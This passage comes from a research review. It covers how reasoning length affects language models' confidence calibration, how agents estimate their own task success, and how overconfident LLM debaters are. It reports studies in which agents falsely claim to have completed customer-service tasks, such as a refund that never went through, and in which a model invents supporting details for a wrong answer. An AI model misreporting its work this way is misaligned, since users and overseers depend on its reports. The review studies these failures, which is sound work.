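One hypothesis is that reasoning exposes errors. While working through a problem, a model may reach a contradiction, generate a rival answer or fail to recall a fact it needs, and any of these should lower its confidence in a bad answer. The opposing hypothesis is that the model settles on an answer early, writes an ever longer case for it, and becomes more confident because the case is long.

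### The commitment model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turned the idea of gathering support into a formal model, the commitment model. It has three steps:

1. The language model draws a first guess, $h_0$, from the answers it finds plausible.
2. It writes its reasoning token by token. Each token depends on the question, the guess and the reasoning so far, so text that fits the guess is more likely than text that contradicts it.
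3. It gives its answer and a confidence, which rises with the share of the reasoning that supports the guess.

Supporting text makes further supporting text more likely, so that share tends to grow with length, and confidence grows with it. Accuracy stays fixed at the chance that the first guess was right. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance that it was wrong and $c(B)$ is mean confidence at budget $B$, then

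$$\text{gap}(B) = c(B) - (1-\varepsilon),$$

which can only stay the same or grow as the budget increases. Suppose first guesses are right 60% of the time. If confidence is 70% after a short chain of reasoning and 90% after a long one, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 30.

This assumes that the model never revises its first guess. If the longer reasoning also corrected enough wrong guesses to raise accuracy to 85%, the gap would shrink to 5 points. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models revise their guesses partway through, and observed this in their own experiment.

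### The calibration drift experiment

Hiremath and Hiremath wrote 47 trap questions. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slips back 2 metres each night. It reaches the top on day 8, but a careless solver says day 10. The prompts asked for four amounts of reasoning, from a direct answer to a complete solution that tries several approaches. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with mean confidence worked out from the published accuracy and gap:

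| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | +49.3 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | +24.9 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | +33.6 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | +24.5 | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath argue that expected calibration error (ECE) first falls and then rises as the reasoning budget grows. In their published results, ECE instead rises from no reasoning to light reasoning, then falls all the way to heavy reasoning. They acknowledge the mismatch and call the result partial support for their thesis.

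More fundamentally, the last two columns can't both be right for the same answers. ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap, even when both are averaged over three runs. A gap of 24.5 points with heavy reasoning therefore requires an ECE of at least 0.245, about 17 times the published figure.

If the gaps are the correct figures, longer reasoning roughly halved overconfidence. From no reasoning to heavy reasoning, confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28. That rise in accuracy is incompatible with the commitment model.

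I wouldn't put much weight on the gaps either, though.

Only 574 of the 1,368 calls produced a usable answer and confidence for a trap question. If the model tended to break the format when it was unsure, the remaining responses would look too confident, and the bias could differ between budgets. The heaviest prompt also told the model to check its work, so the instructions changed along with the length.

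### Evidence of harm

#### Experts' confidence in climate statements

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. For each of 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model had to guess whether the scientists had assigned low, medium, high or very high confidence. With the labels scored from 0 to 3, the model's overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar test about causes of cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

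Overconfidence here means that the model overestimated the experts' confidence. Its answers did not include how confident it was in its own guesses. A model that wrongly labeled a statement "very high" while giving that label only a 40% chance of being right would count as overconfident in this study, but not by the usual definition, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The finding still matters to people who ask models how settled a scientific question is.

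The harm also appeared at a budget of 384 tokens, less than 2% of the maximum. Accuracy in guessing the climate labels peaked at 45.0% with 64–192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum, the same as without reasoning.

#### Questions that stay wrong

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini in their own answers at three depths of reasoning on five question sets. On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, and ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

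Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every depth. ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the lowest depth to the highest.

Accuracy on such questions is zero by construction, so ECE is simply mean confidence. The selection also removes every question on which longer reasoning corrected the answer. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

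| 100 questions | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 70 |
| Confidence on every answer | 75% | 80% |
| Gap, all questions | +25 | +10 |
| ECE on the 30 questions wrong both times | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Longer reasoning cuts the overall gap by 15 points here, yet calibration appears to get worse on the selected questions. The result from Mei and colleagues shows that deeper reasoning failed to lower the models' confidence in their most persistent errors, but not that it made the models more overconfident overall.

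#### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to search. They told most of them to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", so an attempted answer implies some confidence, although the models didn't state how confident they were.

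Longer reasoning rarely raised accuracy consistently, but it often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their reasoning became more than eight times as long. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort.

One of its reasoning traces closely matches the pattern the commitment model describes. The question concerned an honour from AAAI, an association of artificial intelligence researchers. At low effort, the language model declined to answer. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", making up supporting details along the way, and gave the wrong answer.

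Zhao and colleagues also report that when gpt-oss-20b reasons for longer, wrong answers appear earlier as a share of the trace, at 17% instead of 46%. But the longer trace has eight times as many tokens, so the model generates roughly three times as many before it reaches the wrong answer. It then has far more tokens left in which to keep returning to that answer.

Two models, however, gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA with longer reasoning. Wrong answers fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mostly because the models declined to answer more questions. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model answer more often or less often, even when it adds no knowledge.

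### Evidence of benefit

#### Reasoning models and their counterparts

On LifeEval, reasoning models' confidence tracked difficulty better than chat models' did, but the two groups also differed in many other ways. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) made closer comparisons in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, pairing six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built from the same 32-billion-parameter base models and testing them on six datasets. The reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

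Six of those comparisons apparently use copied figures. QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode are different models, but their published results are identical to three decimals on all six datasets. This is unfortunate because Qwen3 can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, which makes it the cleanest comparison in the study.

Further tests with other confidence formats give separate figures for Qwen3. In one, the models wrote a bare probability instead of choosing from ten labelled ranges. These are the results on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions:

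| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 52.4% → 47.7% | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 65.0% → 57.2% | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 52.6% → 45.2% | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 50.9% → 51.7% | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

AUROC improved in all four pairs, but ECE in only one. Reasoning seems to improve fairly reliably how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while its effect on the overall level of confidence depends on how the tester asks.

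#### Which part of the reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. On factual questions, accuracy changed little as the reasoning got longer, but the reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily. The other models showed no such improvement.

They then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gave it back to the model before asking for its confidence. GPT-4.1 did the editing. In one version it removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In another it removed alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. Accuracy plus ECE again gives a rough estimate of mean confidence on TriviaQA:

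| Reasoning the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 85% | 0.689 |
| Its own, unedited | 72.2% | 0.063 | 79% | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 84% | 0.837 |
| Only the supporting steps | 73.1% | 0.161 | 89% | 0.734 |

This experiment provides the most useful evidence on the two hypotheses. Reasoning that contained only support, the kind the commitment model describes, left the language model more confident than no reasoning did. Ordinary reasoning, which also considered alternatives, left it less confident. The commitment model may therefore be right about the effect of one-sided reasoning but wrong to assume that reasoning is always one-sided. The experiment tested only one language model, and the edited reasoning was shorter as well as more one-sided.

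Making the models reason for longer, by adding "Wait," when they tried to stop, did not reliably improve calibration further.

#### Tasks with many solutions

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, asked models for every valid solution to a problem, such as every timetable without a clash or every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to 62. They compared the models' confidence with recall, the share of valid solutions that the model found. With short reasoning, ECE was above 0.78 for all three model families. Long reasoning cut it by at least 0.18, but it stayed above 0.56 for the open-weight models.

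Only one of the three comparisons, Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, uses the same weights in both conditions. The other two compare DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini with o4-mini.

Part of the error may come from the prompt's wording. It asked for confidence "in the proposed answer", which a model could take to mean confidence that the listed solutions are valid, not that the list is complete. With long reasoning on the subset problems, Qwen3-8B found 21% of the solutions and had an ECE of 0.68, which implies a confidence of about 90%. But 86% of the solutions it listed were valid, so its confidence was nearly right as an estimate of validity.

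Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, but hard problems could cause both. To account for this, Guan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after different numbers of reflection steps. More reflection raised recall and lowered confidence, as we would expect if reasoning exposes what the model has missed.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Asking a model for its confidence both before and after it reasons shows more directly what the reasoning does. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give both estimates. The reward for the first estimate depended on how often the model solved the problem over repeated attempts, and the reward for the second depended on whether that particular answer was right.

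On question sets unlike its training data, the 7B model's confidence rose during reasoning by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong. These changes are small, but they show that a model can learn to use its reasoning to judge its answer. Ordinary models may not do this, because the 7B model was rewarded for it during training.

By contrast, training that rewarded only right answers left the 7B model overconfident. On mathematics problems, it reached 78.9% accuracy with an ECE of 0.211, which implies 100% confidence in practically every answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502, which is about chance. Damani and colleagues found the same decline, so how developers train a reasoning model may matter more than how long it reasons.

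### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in what extra reasoning can achieve. A model can work out a sum, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that it never learned. Zhao and colleagues formalise this with a result from information theory. If $A$ is the right answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final response to prompt $c$, then

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c),$$

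where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its response can't contain more information about the answer than the model already had. This limits accuracy, not confidence, since a model could still use the time to realise that it doesn't know.

Longer reasoning is more useful when the model has a search tool. On a set of hard research questions, more reasoning with search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. This fits the contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA in the study by Mei and colleagues.

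It doesn't explain why Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions, but the range of reasoning budgets might. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Mei and Zhao and their colleagues compared more reasoning with less. Early reasoning may bring up the obvious alternatives, and further reasoning may mostly repeat what came before. Lacombe and colleagues found harm from the first few hundred tokens, but they compared confidence with experts' labels rather than with the accuracy of the model's answers.

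How the model uses the extra text also matters. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of each model an earlier answer and its reasoning, then asked for a new confidence estimate but didn't let the model change the answer. Neutral requests to review the reasoning tended to raise confidence. Requests to find flaws lowered it for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but raised it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Nobody seems to have published a test that varies the reasoning budget of a 2026 flagship model and compares its stated confidence with its accuracy on a fixed set of questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* ran newer models at several reasoning settings, but their answers didn't always cover the same questions.

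### A test that would decide

A tester could save a model's answer before it reasons, let the model reason for different lengths, and then ask it how likely the saved answer is to be right. Because the answer is fixed, any change in the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from confidence. Sorting the questions by whether the saved answer was right also avoids the selection problem in the always-wrong analysis, because the groups don't depend on the reasoning that follows.

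The two hypotheses predict different results, as these invented figures show:

| Saved answer | Confidence before reasoning | After, if reasoning exposes errors | After, if reasoning gathers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Wrong | 70% | 40% | 85% |

If the changes have a standard deviation of 40 points, measuring the difference between the two groups to within 5 points takes about 500 questions per group. Half the questions could be problems the model can work out and half could be about facts it may not know, with separate results for each kind.

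To separate the effect of length from that of content, the tester could compare three versions of the added reasoning, all equally long. One argues for the saved answer, one looks for alternatives and one only restates the question. If confidence rises as much after the restatement as after the argument, length alone is inflating it.

The tester should also record the final answer, its confidence and any refusals at each budget, because users see the final answer, not the saved one. A model might become overconfident in the wrong first guesses it keeps, yet correct so many others that its overall gap between confidence and accuracy still shrinks.

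## Agents and debaters judging their own success

An agent may edit files, run commands and read the results dozens of times before anyone can check whether it succeeded. Testers measure its overconfidence by comparing the chance of success it predicts with how often it succeeds, as Suvarna and colleagues did for terminal tasks.

### How a task differs from an answer

An agent that slightly overestimates its accuracy on each step can greatly overestimate its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent's chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it believes it gets each step right 98% of the time, it would predict 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An overestimate of 3 points per step becomes one of 31 points for the task. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the effect is usually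 less severe.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on coding tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code. Success fell from 34.9% to 9.0% over the course of a task, while the share of individual steps passed fell only from 40.7% to 27.8%.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why confidence during a task can separate successes from failures: the task is easy, this attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. The last can mislead testers. If failed attempts tend to run longer, most late steps belong to failures, and confidence that simply falls with time will look informative. In recorded attempts by a 7B Qwen model, a predictor given only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86.

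Comparing attempts at the same task, at the same step, removes the effects of difficulty and position. Hathidara trained the Qwen model's confidence on the outcomes of its own attempts, which cut ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

### Before, during and after the work

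*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) is the most detailed study of when to ask for an estimate of success. The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Three models attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success.

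Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, meaning the proposed changes to the code. Some of the predictions below are the success rate plus the published gap:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
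| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All three models were severely overconfident before and after the work. At both points, their Brier scores were worse than if they had given every attempt a 50% chance, with or without the request to look for bugs.

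#### Less information, slightly better ranking

Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards:

| AUROC / ECE | Before | After | After, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.64 / 0.24 |

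None of these before-and-after differences is statistically significant, and the margins of error on the AUROCs for GPT and Claude are at least 12 points. The difference is in the same direction for all three models, but that would happen one time in four if timing had no effect.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the model gave it a 45% chance of success and warned that it might not know the exact name of the setting in Chromium, the underlying browser software. After the agent finished, the reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

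#### Doubt that doesn't identify failures

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. This reduced overconfidence, and by the last checkpoint Claude was 10 points underconfident. But confidence fell on both successes and failures, and average confidence on the two stayed within 5 points. Claude's confidence fell more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though the second figure is based on only 22 successes and has a margin of error of about 0.14.

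Claude's estimate then rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the finished patch. Much of this increase may come from differences in the prompts. The mid-task prompt included a question about signs of confusion, while the reviewer received only the result, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

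One possible reason is that these agents judged work in their own conversation, where ownership bias could raise their confidence, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate copy. The models, tasks and prompts also differed. A tester could test this explanation by asking the working agent and a separate copy the same question about the same steps.

#### Household agents from late 2026

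Newer models in a different setting judged their own success better after the work than before it. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 100 household tasks in a simulator that sometimes sabotaged the work, for example by making the agent drop an object. All eight had a lower ECE after the work than before, and five had a higher AUROC.

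Confidence here means the chance that the agent's list of completed requirements is exactly right. An agent sure it had failed would therefore report high confidence, so these figures aren't directly comparable with predicted success. A plausible reason for the different result is that the household agents saw the final state of the room, while the code reviewers couldn't run the patch.

The models still made some glaring errors after seeing the result. One agent, told to wash its face and then eat bread, ate an aubergine and reported progress with 96% confidence. False reports of progress also raised the models' confidence that they would finish the task, though by less than true reports did.

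### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to search for flaws before estimating the chance that the patch was correct. This cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini.

One failed patch was supposed to make OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return a missing identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, having found that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

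A single failed patch can't show that the instruction helps reviewers recognise failures, because a reviewer that lowered every estimate would also have lowered this one. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far estimates fell on patches that worked and patches that didn't:

| | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
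| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the instruction lowered all estimates by about the same amount, which improved calibration only because the estimates had been too high. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests that looking for bugs added real information. But these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

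#### Platt scaling

If an instruction only lowers estimates, a formula can do the same job. Platt scaling uses past results to choose two numbers, $a$ and $b$. In one common form, it replaces each confidence $p$ with

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell+b)}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The number $b$ moves all the confidences up or down, and $a$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = -0.92$, for example, a confidence of 90% becomes 44%, 73% becomes 35% and 50% becomes 28%.

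Platt scaling reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT looked for bugs. However, Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they tested the scaling formula on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. Even a formula that turned every estimate into 35%, GPT's success rate on the fitting tasks, would have an ECE of zero on those tasks. The success rate on another 100 tasks would typically differ by about 5 points through chance alone, so the ECE on new tasks would probably be higher than 0.01.

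Yang and colleagues did use separate tasks, with the same formula. Recalibration cut the ECE of forecasts made before the work began from 0.14–0.55 to 0.07–0.13. In one extreme case, where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether its latest action had made progress, all the recalibrated confidences fell into one bin. Their ECE was 0.0003, but they were of little use because the original confidences had an AUROC of only 0.53 and recalibration can't improve the ranking.

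Recalibration needs outcomes from similar tasks because the confidences alone don't show how wrong they are. Suppose a company fits the formula on tasks where GPT succeeds 35% of the time, then uses it on easier work where GPT succeeds 70% of the time. If GPT still predicts 73%, the formula will lower this nearly correct estimate to 35%. A team starting on a new kind of task has no outcomes for fitting the formula, so it may have to rely on a bug-hunting reviewer until it has checked enough results.

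### Deciding whether to start

Barkan and colleagues also tested what overconfidence costs models that lose money when they fail. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each of which earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. If the chance of success is $p$, accepting a contract earns $2p-1$ dollars on average, so it pays only when $p$ is above 50%. The researchers chose contracts so that a model could complete half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per offer.

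The models learned the outcome of each contract they accepted. GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting only about half the offers by the fifth contract. Its profits rose although its AUROC did not, because it made better use of its existing ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

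### When agents report success

Most agents finish a task by reporting that it is done, without giving a probability that they succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline cases and 47% of failed retail cases. For example, an agent might say that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it.

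These percentages cover only failures. If every successful agent also said it had finished, about 12% of all completion claims in the two settings were false, which is still a serious error rate for customers who have no reason to check.

In telecom cases, where the simulated user could check the result, agents made false claims in only 3% of failures. The rate may have been lower because the user could check, but telecom support also involves different tasks. Having another language model read the conversation was a weak substitute for checking, with an AUROC of at most 0.65.

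Running an agent repeatedly doesn't necessarily reveal its overconfidence either. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 software problems. It submitted a patch every time, but on 19 problems all five patches failed. The failed patches for a problem resembled one another far more than patches for different problems did. Some resemblance is inevitable because they address the same bug, but this agreement could easily mislead a tester who took it as a sign of confidence.

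Research agents can misread their progress as well. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had a GPT-5 agent try to improve on published machine-learning methods, and it beat the supplied baseline in 1 of 15 runs. The paper lists "overconfidence in weak hypotheses" among the agent's failures, but it didn't measure the gains the agent expected, so we can't compare them with the actual gains. The clearest examples of misread progress come from how the agent monitored its jobs. In one run it was too optimistic, sending more than 55 messages to check a stalled job as if it were still running. In another it was too pessimistic and cancelled three jobs because their logs were empty.

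Telling an agent to check its work may do little. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict their scores on scientific tasks, and the predictions were too high on average. Stronger instructions to verify the result only raised the share of runs that compared it with a reference from 19% to 22%. A tool that scored the work against the correct solution greatly reduced the prediction error, but it let an agent simply read off its score. A real product would have to use weaker checks, such as a set of tests, which would probably help less.

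### Two debaters who both expect to win

A debate lets a tester detect overconfidence without knowing who won. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten models on six policy questions. After each speech, both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of debates, both models ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

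If exactly one side wins, the two chances must add up to 100%:

$$P(\text{A wins}) + P(\text{B wins}) = 1.$$

Half of all debaters win, so calibrated confidence has to average 50% over many debates. The debaters' average confidence was too high by about 23 percentage points after the opening speeches and about 33 after the closing ones. In a single debate, two calibrated debaters could occasionally both put their chances above 50%, because neither saw the other's latest speech before giving its number. If they had the same information, they couldn't both be right to claim 75%, since the two probabilities would have to add up to 100%.

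The calculation requires only that each debate has one winner. This matters because the winners were hard to determine. AI judges often disagreed with one another and even with their own earlier verdicts.

One weakness is that the models were told to think of their numbers as bets in dollars. Someone who is 60% sure of winning might sensibly bet more than $60 at even odds, so some of the numbers may not be probabilities. But when models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their opening numbers averaged 50.0%, which suggests that they mostly used the scale correctly. Their average still rose to 57.1% by the end.

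Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise in their confidence during the debate to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. They still finished 20 points too confident.
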